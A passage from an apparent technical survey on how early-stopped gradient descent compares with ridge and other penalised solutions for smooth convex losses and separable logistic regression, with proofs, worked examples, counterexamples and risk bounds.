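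Even for squared loss and fixed features, the formulas take the eigenvalues and the position of the true signal as given. They can show that gradient flow is nearly as accurate as ridge, but both may have large errors. Whether a near-interpolator has risk close to the noise floor depends on the distribution of the inputs and the signal. Extending the comparison to other convex losses requires a proof that works directly with norms and training errors, because there are no longer fixed directions in which to compare two filters.

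## Inequalities for every smooth convex loss

### The basic inequality

When the eigen-directions change, the two paths can still be compared if the training error is convex in the weights and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant $M$ times the distance moved. Linear and kernel models have both properties under logistic loss and under squared loss, where $M$ is the largest eigenvalue $s_1$. Poisson regression is convex but not smooth, because its loss contains an exponential whose curvature is unbounded. The training error of a neural network is generally not convex in the weights.

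Write $f(w)$ for the training error at weights $w$, halved in the case of squared loss so that time has the same units as before. Gradient descent starts at $w_0=0$ and takes steps of size $\eta\le1/M$, so after $T$ steps it has trained for a time $t=\eta T$. For every weight vector $z$,

$$f(w_T)-f(z)\le\frac{1}{2t}\Big(\|z\|^2-\|w_T-z\|^2\Big).$$

Paik and colleagues call this the basic inequality. The comparison point $z$ can be any point, including a minimiser of the training error, a penalised solution or the unknown true weights. If the step sizes vary, $t$ is their sum.

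Their proof has three steps, beginning with how much closer to $z$ a single update brings the weights. Since $w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\nabla f(w_k)$, expanding the square gives

$$\|w_k-z\|^2-\|w_{k+1}-z\|^2=2\eta\,\langle\nabla f(w_k),\,w_k-z\rangle-\eta^2\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2 .$$

The second step turns the right-hand side into a difference of training errors. Convexity implies that $\langle\nabla f(w_k),w_k-z\rangle\ge f(w_k)-f(z)$. Smoothness, with $\eta\le1/M$, implies that each update lowers the training error by at least $\frac\eta2\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2$. The training error therefore never rises, and for every $k<T$

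$$f(w_T)\le f(w_{k+1})\le f(w_k)-\frac\eta2\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2 .$$

Combining these facts gives

$$2\eta\big(f(w_T)-f(z)\big)\le\|w_k-z\|^2-\|w_{k+1}-z\|^2 .$$

Summing this over $k=0,\dots,T-1$ cancels the intermediate distances and leaves $\|w_0-z\|^2-\|w_T-z\|^2$ on the right. Dividing by $2\eta T$ completes the proof.

Most of this is textbook material. Setting $z$ to a minimiser and dropping the term $\|w_T-z\|^2$ gives the standard result that the training error approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/T$. Keeping that term and leaving $z$ free makes the inequality useful for studying regularisation. Paik and colleagues credit earlier work, including Ji and Telgarsky's, with this use. They also prove a version for mirror descent, which replaces squared Euclidean distance with other measures of distance.

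### The matching inequality for a penalised solution

Let $u_\lambda$ minimise $f(w)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$. For squared loss this is half the ridge objective, so $\lambda$ means the same as in the previous sections. The inequality behind the match between penalties and norm limits in the first section becomes, in this notation,

$$f(u_\lambda)-f(z)\le\frac\lambda2\Big(\|z\|^2-\|u_\lambda\|^2\Big).$$

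At $\lambda=1/t$ this differs from the basic inequality in only one term, where the squared norm of the penalised solution replaces the squared distance between the gradient descent iterate and $z$. Statisticians routinely start from the penalised version, with $z$ as the true weights, to bound an estimator's error, and much of that reasoning carries over to early stopping.

The penalised solution satisfies a stronger inequality as well. The penalty adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction, so moving from $u_\lambda$ to $z$ raises the objective by at least $\frac\lambda2\|u_\lambda-z\|^2$. Hence

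$$f(u_\lambda)-f(z)\le\frac\lambda2\Big(\|z\|^2-\|u_\lambda\|^2-\|u_\lambda-z\|^2\Big).$$

The basic inequality at $t=1/\lambda$ therefore holds for the penalised solution too, with $\frac\lambda2\|u_\lambda\|^2$ to spare.

### Norms at equal training error

Suppose that $w_T$ and $z$ have equal training error. The left-hand side of the basic inequality is then zero, so

$$\|w_T-z\|\le\|z\|\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad\|w_T\|\le2\|z\| .$$

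The conclusion no longer involves the training time, the step size or the smoothness constant. It also holds if $z$ has the lower training error of the two.

The most informative choice of $z$ is the smallest-norm model with training error at most $f(w_T)$, which lies on the regularisation path. Wherever gradient descent stops, the model's norm is therefore at most twice the smallest norm possible at that training error. The comparison of norms required by the 2021 proposal of Koehler and colleagues now holds for every smooth convex loss, but with a factor of 2 instead of the 1.2985 for squared loss.

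This choice of $z$ also limits the angle between the two models. The models with training error at most $f(w_T)$ form a convex set, and $z$ is the point of that set nearest the origin. The whole set must then lie on the far side of the plane through $z$ perpendicular to $z$, so $\langle w_T,z\rangle\ge\|z\|^2$. Squaring $\|w_T-z\|\le\|z\|$ gives $\|w_T\|^2\le2\langle w_T,z\rangle$. Together these imply

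$$\cos(w_T,z)\ge\max\Big\{\frac{\|z\|}{\|w_T\|},\ \frac{\|w_T\|}{2\|z\|}\Big\}\ge\frac1{\sqrt2}.$$

The last inequality holds because the two fractions multiply to 1/2, so they cannot both be below $1/\sqrt2$. So at equal training error, the two models are at most 45 degrees apart, and the norm ratio lies between 1 and 2.

Gradient descent may jump past the training error $f(z)$ of a comparison point $z$ fixed in advance, without ever matching it. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) therefore stop at a step $T$ with $f(w_T)\le f(z)\le f(w_{T-1})$. Applying the inequality to step $T-1$ gives $\|w_{T-1}-z\|\le\|z\|$, and the final update moves the weights by only $\eta\|\nabla f(w_{T-1})\|$.

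### An envelope for the penalised objective

The basic inequality also shows how well gradient descent does on an objective that it never sees. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and then $2ab\le2a^2+\frac12b^2$,

$$\|z\|^2-\|w_T-z\|^2\le2\|z\|\|w_T\|-\|w_T\|^2\le2\|z\|^2-\frac12\|w_T\|^2 .$$

Paik and colleagues substitute this into the basic inequality and minimise over $z$, which gives

$$\min_z\Big(f(z)+\frac{\|z\|^2}{4t}\Big)\le f(w_T)+\frac{\|w_T\|^2}{4t}\le\min_z\Big(f(z)+\frac{\|z\|^2}{t}\Big).$$

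The lower bound holds because no model's objective can be below the minimum. The outer expressions are the minimum penalised objectives at $\lambda=1/(2t)$ and $\lambda=2/t$. Gradient descent's objective at the weaker penalty is therefore no greater than the minimum at a penalty four times as strong. If the loss is never negative, gradient descent's objective is also at most four times the minimum at the weaker penalty, because quadrupling the penalty term can at most quadruple the objective.

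A one-weight example shows how far apart the two limits can be. With $f(w)=\frac12(1-w)^2$ and very small steps, gradient descent reaches $w=0.632$ at $t=1$. The middle expression is then 0.1676, close to the lower limit of 0.1667 and well below the upper limit of 0.3333, so in this case gradient descent is almost optimal for the weaker penalty.

### A comparison at equal time and penalty

The envelope compares values of an objective, not the weights themselves. Wu and colleagues compare the weights directly, pairing each training time with the penalty $\lambda=1/t$. Their result follows from adding two of the inequalities above. Write $w$ for the gradient descent iterate and $u$ for the penalised solution. The basic inequality with $z=u$ is

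$$f(w)+\frac{\|w-u\|^2}{2t}\le f(u)+\frac{\|u\|^2}{2t},$$

and the stronger inequality for the penalised solution, with $z=w$, is

$$f(u)+\frac{\|u\|^2}{2t}+\frac{\|w-u\|^2}{2t}\le f(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2t}.$$

In the sum, both training errors and the terms in $\|u\|^2$ cancel, leaving

$$\|w-u\|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\|w\| .$$

The penalised solution thus lies in a ball around $w$ whose radius is 71% of the norm of $w$. Seen from the origin, every point of this ball is within 45 degrees of $w$. By the triangle inequality, the norms satisfy

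$$0.585\,\|u\|\le\|w\|\le3.415\,\|u\| .$$

This theorem applies at every training time and to every smooth convex loss, even one with no minimiser, such as logistic loss on separable data.

The range of norms is wide partly because $\lambda=1/t$ does not pair models with the same training error. For squared loss, the filters in the previous section keep the norm ratio between 1 and 1.2985. In Friedman and Popescu's example of two inputs with covariance 0.9, the ratio at $t=1$ is 1.30, close to the maximum, but the directions differ by only half a degree.

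### Closer bounds under strong convexity

Wu and colleagues' bound is relative, so the distance it allows between the two paths grows with the norm of the weights. A bound that shrinks to zero is possible if the training error is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some $m>0$ in every direction. Both paths then end at the single minimiser $\hat w$.

Suggala and colleagues derived such a bound for gradient flow by studying how fast the gradient shrinks along each path. They pair time $t$ with the penalty

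$$\lambda(t)=\frac{cm}{e^{cMt}-1},\qquad c=\frac{2m}{m+M},$$

and prove that

$$\|w(t)-u_{\lambda(t)}\|\le\frac{\|\nabla f(0)\|}{m}\Big(e^{-mt}-\frac{c}{e^{cMt}-1+c}\Big).$$

When $m=M$, the curvature is the same in every direction and the bound is zero, so the paths coincide, as they do in least squares with equal eigenvalues. When $m<M$, the bound starts at zero, rises and eventually decays like $e^{-mt}$.

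The penalty here falls exponentially because gradient flow approaches the minimiser of a strongly convex function exponentially fast. With a penalty of $1/t$, the regularised solution's distance from the minimiser generally shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow to match gradient flow late in training.

Earlier in training, this pairing can be poor. Take least squares with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and a minimiser entirely along the weaker direction. At $t=10$ the formula gives $\lambda=0.0035$. Gradient flow has then fitted 63% of the minimiser and ridge 97%, so the two differ by 33% of its norm, the most the theorem allows. With the simpler rule $\lambda=1/t$, ridge fits 50%, which is only 13% away. The bound is therefore sharp for its own pairing, and only a better pairing can improve it. Suggala and colleagues expected this and tried other pairings in an appendix.

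A conference reviewer of the paper by Suggala and colleagues also objected that a cruder bound decays at the same rate, $e^{-mt}$, when $m\ne M$. This bound limits the distance between the paths by adding their separate distances from the minimiser. In the example above, it gives 40% of the norm, compared with 33% from the theorem. Late in training, the theorem therefore establishes little more than that both models are near the same endpoint.

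The same reviewer called strong convexity restrictive, and it fails in overparameterised models because some changes to the weights leave every training prediction unchanged. For least squares, it holds again if we consider only the span of the training inputs, which contains both paths, and $m$ is then the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. However, $e^{-mt}$ becomes small only once gradient flow has nearly fitted the weakest direction, and early stopping is usually meant to halt well before that.

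### Two paths with different endpoints

Without strong convexity, the two paths may not even end at the same point. Suggala and colleagues show this with the function

$$f(x,y)=\frac{(x+1)^2}{y+100},$$

which is convex for $y>-100$. Every point with $x=-1$ is a minimiser. They start gradient flow at $(2,1)$ and penalise the squared distance from that point. As the penalty vanishes, the penalised solution approaches the minimiser nearest the start, which is $(-1,1)$.

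Gradient flow drifts upwards on its way. Wherever $x\ne-1$, a larger $y$ lowers the function, so the flow increases $y$ as it moves towards the line $x=-1$. Once there, the gradient is zero and nothing brings $y$ back. Dividing the equation for $\dot y$ by the one for $\dot x$ gives

$$\frac{dy}{dx}=-\frac{x+1}{2(y+100)},$$

so $(y+100)^2+\frac12(x+1)^2$ stays constant, and the flow ends at about $(-1,\,1.022)$. The penalised solution avoids this drift because the penalty acts on $y$ throughout, and at the end of the path only the nearest minimiser remains.

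This example shows that the distance between the paths does not tend to zero for every smooth convex loss. No fixed number can bound the distance either, because scaling both coordinates by the same factor also scales the gap. A general bound must therefore be proportional to the distance travelled, as in the theorem of Wu and colleagues. They cite this example as the reason their result cannot be improved without further assumptions.

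The gap in the example is small, though. Seen from the starting point, the two endpoints are only 0.4 degrees apart, which does not show whether 45 degrees is the right limit. Replacing $y+100$ by $y$ moves the end of the flow to $(-1,\,2.35)$ and widens the angle to 24 degrees. A steeper family of functions reaches the limit. For $p\ge2$ the function

$$f(x,y)=\frac{|x|^p}{y^{p-1}}$$

is convex for $y>0$, and gradient flow keeps $y^2+(1-\frac1p)x^2$ constant. From the starting point $(1,b)$, the penalised path ends at $(0,b)$ and the flow at $\big(0,\sqrt{b^2+1-1/p}\big)$. As $b$ tends to zero and $p$ grows, the displacements from the start approach $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. These functions are defined only on a half-plane, but for each $p$ and $b$ the curvature is bounded in a convex region containing both paths, which is all that the proofs require.

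The angle in the theorem is therefore the best possible. The norm ratio in this family approaches $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, and both endpoints have the same training error. So the best factor for norms at equal training error, over all smooth convex losses, is between 1.41 and 2. The 2021 proposal needs a factor close to 1, which convexity and smoothness alone cannot guarantee.

This kind of drift cannot happen in linear models, because gradient descent from zero never leaves the span of the training inputs. If the loss is strictly convex in the predictions and has a minimiser, all minimisers make the same training predictions and differ only in directions perpendicular to that span. The paths then share an endpoint, as they do in least squares. For an arbitrary set of minimisers, Paik and colleagues prove that gradient descent ends no further from the nearest minimiser than it started. The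 family above approaches this bound too.

### When a search path is a penalty path

Gradient descent may follow the regularisation path of a penalty other than the squared norm. In *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, Qian and Qian (2019) ask when a path through weight space consists of minimisers of $f+\lambda\psi$ for a single convex function $\psi$ as $\lambda$ varies. The function $\psi$ stays fixed along the path, unlike the generalised ridge penalty in the previous section, whose matrix $Q_t$ changes with the stopping time.

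Their answer consists of three geometric conditions. Each point $w$ of the path has a plane through it perpendicular to the gradient $\nabla f(w)$, and the plane's uphill side is the side towards which $f$ increases. A point on the path with higher training error than another must lie strictly on the uphill side of the other's plane. Points with equal training error must share a plane. The uphill sides of all the planes must also have a region in common, where the minimum of $\psi$ can lie.

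To see why the condition on higher training error is necessary, suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both on a penalty path and $f(a)>f(b)$. Then $\psi(a)<\psi(b)$, since otherwise $b$ would have a lower penalised objective than $a$ at the penalty strength that $a$ minimises. At $b$ the gradients of $f$ and $\lambda\psi$ cancel, so $f$ and $\psi$ increase in opposite directions. Because $\psi$ is convex, it decreases from $b$ towards any point where its value is smaller, including $a$, so $f$ initially increases in that direction.

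For a finite sequence of points, Qian and Qian prove that these conditions are also sufficient. They build nested convex sets, each touching the plane at the corresponding point on the path, and use their boundaries as the level sets of $\psi$. A continuous path needs only the conditions on unequal training errors and on the common region, but the result is approximate. For any tolerance, there is a convex penalty whose minimisers stay within that distance of the path.

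Gradient flow on least squares meets the conditions at any finite time. The gradient's component along each eigenvector of the Hessian shrinks without changing sign, so any two gradients along the path have a positive inner product. Earlier points therefore lie uphill of later ones, and a point slightly uphill of the origin is on the uphill side of every plane. A path that turned back sharply enough could violate the conditions.

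This result contributes little to a theory of generalisation. The penalty is constructed from a path that is already known, so it depends on the labels as well as the inputs. It need not be a norm or have a simple formula, and its existence implies nothing about the accuracy of the models on the path.

### The missing constants

All the bounds in this section are deterministic, meaning they hold for any labels, including labels chosen to make gradient descent perform as badly as possible. This generality makes them less accurate, and Paik and colleagues describe their own inequalities as "somewhat coarse". A factor of 2 in the norm is harmless when the aim is to show that the error shrinks at a certain rate as $n$ grows, but it matters a great deal for near-interpolators, whose risk stays above their training error by a fixed amount.

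The hand-worked example from the first section shows how much a factor of two in the norm can weaken a guarantee. At the best stopping time, the training error is 0.25 and the error on fresh labels is 1.75, a gap of 1.5. Suppose a bound on this gap equals 1.5 at the norm of the ridge solution and grows in proportion to the squared norm. Gradient descent and ridge coincide in this example, but the basic inequality alone allows gradient descent a norm twice as large. The bound on the gap would then be 6, and the resulting guarantee of 6.25 would be worse than the error of 4 from predicting zero everywhere.

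## Theorems on logistic regression with separable data

### Why the weights grow without limit

Logistic loss is smooth and convex, so the previous section's bounds on norms and angles apply to it. In an overparameterised model, however, the training loss has no minimiser. The optimisation path and the regularisation path therefore have no endpoints, and we must compare them as both go to infinity.

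Logistic regression predicts one of two classes, with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The model gives an input $x$ the score $x^\top w$, predicts the class from the sign of the score, and assigns the label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x^\top w})$. The training error is

$$f(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\big(1+e^{-y_ix_i^\top w}\big).$$

The training data are separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly, meaning that $y_ix_i^\top w>0$ for all $i$. When the inputs are linearly independent, the equations $x_i^\top w=y_i$ have a solution for any labels, so the model can separate even randomly labelled data. Scaling up a separating $w$ brings the logistic loss $f$ arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite $w$ reaches zero. Gradient descent with small steps drives $f$ towards zero, so the norm of the weights grows without limit.

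The weights grow slowly. Suppose there is a single input $x=1$ with label 1, and the logistic loss is replaced by $e^{-w}$, which it approaches when $w$ is large. Gradient flow from zero then solves $\dot w=e^{-w}$, so $w=\ln(1+t)$. After a million units of training time, the weight is only 13.8.

Rescaling the weights changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted classes, which depend only on the direction of $w$. The margin of a unit vector $u$ is $\min_iy_ix_i^\top u$. If $u$ classifies every example correctly, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training input. The maximum-margin direction is the unit vector with the largest margin.

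Gradient descent converges to this direction on every separable dataset, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. For almost all datasets,

$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\text{a bounded remainder},$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $y_ix_i^\top\hat w\ge1$ for every $i$. An example with a large score $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-m}$. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore come to dominate the gradient, and the weights turn towards a combination of those inputs. The training error falls like $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only like $1/\ln t$.

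### A shared limiting direction

The regularisation path has the same limiting direction as gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and co-authors with showing in 2004 that penalised solutions approach the maximum-margin direction as the penalty vanishes. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020), Ji, Dudík and colleagues proved that this agreement does not depend on the exponential tail of the logistic loss.

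They assume separable data and a loss that is convex, differentiable and strictly decreasing to zero in the score $y_ix_i^\top w$. The step size $\eta$ must be at most $1/(2f(w_0))$, and small enough that each step lowers the training error by at least $\frac\eta2\|\nabla f\|^2$. Write $\bar w_R$ for the norm-constrained estimator with limit $R$. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{w_t}{\|w_t\|}=\lim_{R\to\infty}\frac{\bar w_R}{R}$$

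whenever either limit exists.

One half of the proof uses the single-step inequality from which the basic inequality follows. No model in the ball of radius $R$ has a lower training error than $\bar w_R$, so a step of gradient descent inside the ball never takes the weights further from $\bar w_R$. Suppose that gradient descent converges in direction to $\bar u$, while $\bar w_R$ stays at an angle of 30 degrees to $\bar u$ for arbitrarily large $R$. As the weights move out along $\bar u$, they come within $0.500R$ of $\bar w_R$ and then move away to a distance of $0.518R$ before leaving the ball, which contradicts the inequality.

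For the other half, suppose that the constrained path converges in direction to $\bar u$. Ji and colleagues show that $\bar u$ must have a positive margin. So for any fixed $\alpha>0$, the point $(1+\alpha)\|w\|\bar u$ has no higher training error than $w$ once $\|w\|$ is large enough. By convexity, as gradient flow moves $w$, its component along $\bar u$ then grows by at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ for each unit of growth in $\|w\|$. Since $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily small, the direction of $w$ tends to $\bar u$.

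Ji and colleagues extend the theorem to data that are only partly separable, if the loss has a positive second derivative. Within the span of the part that no linear model can separate, both paths converge to the same finite point. Their components perpendicular to that span share a limiting direction if either has one.

The shared direction need not have a large margin. Consider $n-1$ copies of the input $(0.1,0.1)$ and one input $(0.6,-0.8)$, all with label 1. The largest possible margin is 0.136 for every $n$. With a loss that equals $1/z$ for scores $z\ge1$, both paths approach a direction whose margin shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and is about 0.01 with 10,000 copies. Under this loss, an example's influence falls slowly as its score grows, so the many copies outweigh the single input. Ji and colleagues also construct a loss that alternates between $e^{-z}$ and $1/z$, for which neither path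 converges to a direction.

As they point out, the theorem is about late stopping. It does not limit the angle between the paths at the moderate training times that early stopping uses, where the general guarantee is the 45-degree bound. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (Xiao and Jia, 2026) shows that we can learn little from a limiting direction about the path before it. When training starts from large weights, the loss on new data can peak midway even if it is near zero at the start and end.

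### The distance between the paths

Two paths can share a direction and still drift apart, because a shrinking angle multiplied by a growing norm can have any limit. Wu and colleagues studied this distance in the paper that contains the 45-degree theorem. Their result depends on how the training examples combine to form $\hat w$, which is always a sum

$$\hat w=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,$$

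with $\alpha_i=0$ for every example that is not on the margin. The examples with $\alpha_i>0$ are the support vectors. If they span all the training inputs, one can choose a penalty $\lambda(t)$ for each training time so that

$$\|w_t-u_{\lambda(t)}\|\to0,$$

even though both norms tend to infinity. The condition is common in high dimensions, where every training example is often a support vector.

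To see why, split the weights into a component $w_1$ along the maximum-margin direction and a remainder $\bar w$ perpendicular to it. Let $\gamma$ be the maximum margin and $\bar x_i$ the perpendicular part of $x_i$. When $w_1$ is large, the training error is close to

$$\frac1n\,e^{-\gamma w_1}\,G(\bar w),\qquad G(\bar w)=\sum_{i\text{ on the margin}}e^{-y_i\bar x_i^\top\bar w}.$$

Under the support-vector condition, any change in $\bar w$ within the span of the data lowers the score of at least one support vector, so $G$ has a finite minimiser. The perpendicular part of gradient descent converges to that minimiser. The perpendicular part of the penalised solution does too, because the penalty's gradient in each component is proportional to that component, and $\bar w$ stays bounded while $w_1$ grows. If we choose $\lambda(t)$ to match the first components, the difference between the gradient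 descent iterate and the penalised solution therefore tends to zero.

The inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-2)$, both with label 1, satisfy the condition. Under exponential loss, the second weight tends to $-0.231$ on both paths. When the first weight is 10, gradient flow has reached this value and the penalised solution is at $-0.220$. The gap between the two shrinks in inverse proportion to the norm.

### A dataset of two points

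Wu and colleagues also give a dataset on which the paths separate. It has two examples with label 1,

$$x_1=(\gamma,0),\qquad x_2=(\gamma,\gamma_2),\qquad 0<\gamma_2<\gamma<1 .$$

The maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$, and both examples lie on the margin. But $\hat w=(1/\gamma,0)$ is a multiple of $x_1$ alone, so $\alpha_2=0$ and the only support vector is $x_1$, which does not span the data.

With exponential loss in place of logistic loss, the training error is

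$$f(w)=\tfrac12e^{-\gamma w_1}\big(1+e^{-\gamma_2w_2}\big).$$

Gradient flow moves in the direction of $-\nabla f$, while the penalised solution $u$ is itself a positive multiple of $-\nabla f(u)$. The same expression therefore gives the slope of one path and the ratio of coordinates on the other:

$$\frac{dw_2}{dw_1}=\frac{\gamma_2/\gamma}{1+e^{\gamma_2w_2}},\qquad \frac{u_2}{u_1}=\frac{\gamma_2/\gamma}{1+e^{\gamma_2u_2}} .$$

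Compare the paths at equal first coordinates, and let $q=\gamma_2^2w_1/\gamma$. Writing $v$ for $\gamma_2$ times the second coordinate, the solutions are

$$e^v+v-1=q\quad\text{for gradient flow},\qquad v\,(1+e^v)=q\quad\text{for the penalised solution}.$$

For large $q$, gradient flow has $v\approx\ln q$ and the penalised solution has $v\approx\ln q-\ln\ln q$.

| $q$ | $v$, gradient flow | $v$, penalised | Gap | $\ln\ln q$ |
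|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| $10^4$ | 9.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| $10^6$ | 13.8 | 11.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| $10^{12}$ | 27.6 | 24.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Choosing a different penalty cannot eliminate the distance between gradient flow and the regularisation path. The path is almost horizontal here, so raising its second coordinate to match gradient flow would require a far larger change in the first. The distance therefore grows like $\ln\ln\|w_t\|$ for every rule that matches penalties to training times.

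The divergence has no practical consequences, though. The first weight grows only logarithmically with training time, so reaching even the first row of the table takes more than $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) units of time. The gap also becomes negligible relative to the norm, as the theorem of Ji and colleagues implies.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the distance always tends to either zero or infinity on separable data. In the conference version of their paper, they expect the limit to depend on the data's projection perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction. If every direction in that projection misclassifies some example, the distance tends to zero. In the two-point dataset, the projection leaves one example at zero and the other on the positive side, so the positive direction misclassifies neither. Wu and colleagues expect the distance to tend to infinity whenever such a direction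 exists.

A small change to the dataset gives a counterexample. Let the inputs be $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, both with label 1. The maximum-margin direction is still $(1,0)$ and the projection has the same form, but the second example is no longer on the margin. Under exponential loss,

$$\frac{dw_2}{dw_1}=\frac1{e^{w_1+w_2}+2},\qquad \frac{u_2}{u_1}=\frac1{e^{u_1+u_2}+2}.$$

On the gradient-flow path, $w_2$ rises to a limit of $\frac13\ln4\approx0.46$. On the regularisation path, $u_2$ is smaller than $u_1e^{-u_1}$ and returns to zero. The distance between the paths therefore tends to about 0.46. With logistic loss, the distance also tends to a positive, finite limit. The second example adds to $w_2$ early in training, before its score becomes large, and nothing later removes that weight. So the conjecture is false as stated, and any corrected version must account for whether the examples outside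 the support vectors lie on the margin.

### Stopping early when labels are noisy

The distance results hold for any labels and do not involve accuracy on new data. For that, Wu and colleagues assume that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and that the labels follow a logistic model with true weights $w^*$:

$$\Pr(y\mid x)=\frac1{1+e^{-y\,x^\top w^*}} .$$

The total variance $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ and the variance of the true score, $\|w^*\|_\Sigma^2=w^{*\top}\Sigma w^*$, must both be finite, but the norm $\|w^*\|$ may be infinite. If the variance of the true score is bounded, the labels contain a constant amount of noise and no classifier is perfect. Even so, the training data are separable with probability one if $\Sigma$ has rank at least $n$.

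They measure accuracy in three ways. The logistic risk $L(w)$ is the expected logistic loss on a fresh example. The classification error is the probability of predicting its label wrongly. The calibration error $C(w)$ is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the label 1. As $w^*$ minimises all three, the excess of each is its value minus its value at $w^*$. They are related by

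$$\text{excess classification error}\;\le\;2\sqrt{C(w)}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\big(L(w)-L(w^*)\big)} .$$

An excess logistic risk of 0.005, for example, guarantees an excess classification error of at most 0.1. A model can classify well and still be badly calibrated, so the converse does not hold.

The stopping rule compares the training error with that of a simplified version of the true model. Rank the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ by how much each contributes to the variance of the true score. Let $w^*_{\le k}$ be the part of $w^*$ in the first $k$ of these directions, and $w^*_{>k}$ the rest. Gradient descent stops at the first step $T$ at which

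$$f(w_T)\le f(w^*_{\le k}) .$$

This is an oracle stopping time because it depends on the unknown $w^*$. The theorems therefore show how accurate gradient descent can be with ideal tuning, but do not provide a usable stopping rule.

By the basic inequality, $\|w_T\|$ is at most $2\|w^*_{\le k}\|$ plus the length of one step. For weights of norm at most $B$, a standard uniform convergence bound limits the gap between logistic risk and training error to about $B\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The stopped model thus has almost as low a risk as $w^*_{\le k}$. The risk of $w^*_{\le k}$ in turn exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most $\frac18\|w^*_{>k}\|_\Sigma^2$, because the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most $1/4$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the result is

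$$L(w_T)-L(w^*)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*_{\le k}\|^2\}\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}}+\|w^*_{>k}\|_\Sigma^2 .$$

For fixed $k$, the first term tends to zero as $n$ grows. If $k$ also grows, but slowly enough that $\|w^*_{\le k}\|^2\ln^2n$ stays small compared with $n$, both terms tend to zero. With the right stopping time, gradient descent therefore approaches the best possible logistic risk, calibration and classification error on every problem of this kind, even if $\|w^*\|$ is infinite. The bound on logistic risk holds even if the labels don't follow a logistic model, but the conclusions about calibration and classification require that they do.

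A second theorem gives a faster rate when $\|w^*\|$ is finite. Gradient descent then runs slightly longer, until its training error reaches $f(w^*)$. Assuming also that $\|w^*\|$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ are not too small and that the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is bounded, the excess logistic risk is at most of order

$$\|w^*\|\left(\frac kn+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{n}}+\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}\,\ln\big(n\|w^*\|\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\delta\big)}{n}\right)$$

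for any $k$, where $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. The improvement comes from the curvature of the logistic risk near $w^*$. Models with low excess risk must be close to $w^*$, so the proof has to control random fluctuations only in that neighbourhood.

Suppose the eigenvalues fall like $i^{-2}$ and the contributions to the variance of the true score fall like $i^{-4}$. The first theorem then gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ and the second gives $n^{-2/3}$, up to logarithms. If the contributions fall only like $i^{-2}$, $\|w^*\|$ is infinite, so the second theorem does not apply, and the first gives $n^{-1/3}$. For a fixed number $d$ of equally important directions, the first theorem gives $\sqrt{d/n}$ and the second gives $d/n$. Paik and colleagues, who derived their own risk bound for logistic regression from the basic inequality, describe the $d/n$ rate as the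 sharper result.

In both theorems, gradient descent stops at a training error close to or above the noise floor, because $f(w^*)$ is an average of $n$ losses whose expected value is the noise floor. The theorems therefore do not cover models that fit the training data much more closely. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds do not capture the true trade-off between bias and variance, which is better understood for squared loss.

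The bounds also cannot show whether early stopping is better than a penalty, because the same proofs work for penalised solutions. Wu and colleagues leave open whether either method can achieve a better rate of logistic risk or calibration than the other. For linear regression, the later risk comparison by Wu and colleagues shows that ridge cannot achieve a better rate than early stopping.

### Training without stopping

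If training continues indefinitely, the norm of the weights diverges while their direction converges. Wu and colleagues prove that the logistic risk of any such sequence of models tends to infinity and that its calibration error stays above a positive constant. For example, if an input has a true probability of 0.8 of having the label 1, its predicted probability tends to either 0 or 1 as the weights grow, so the squared difference from 0.8 tends to at least 0.04. At least one label in five contradicts the prediction, and the loss on each of these is roughly the size of the score, which grows without limit.

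The logistic risk grows only in proportion to the norm, and hence to $\ln t$. The same argument applies to penalised solutions as the penalty tends to zero. Multiplying all the weights by a suitable constant after training could also reverse much of this increase in risk. Such rescaling does not change the classification error, which is therefore a fairer measure for comparing early-stopped models with interpolators.

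Wu and colleagues' lower bound on this error applies to every interpolator, meaning any classifier that labels all the training examples correctly. It holds when the true score depends on only $k$ independent directions, $n$ is at least a constant times $k\ln k$, and the rank $d$ of $\Sigma$ is of order $n\ln n$. Since $n$ is much larger than $k$, any classifier that uses only the $k$ informative directions gets a constant fraction of the noisy training labels clearly wrong. An interpolator must fit those examples using directions that carry no information about the label, which tilts it away from $w^*$.

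As stated, the theorem gives an excess classification error of at least order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. But the proof ends with the inequality $1-1/\sqrt{1+x}\ge c\sqrt x$ for $x$ of order $n/d$, which fails when $x$ is small because the left side is then about $x/2$. The argument therefore supports only a lower bound of order $n/d$, or $1/\ln n$.

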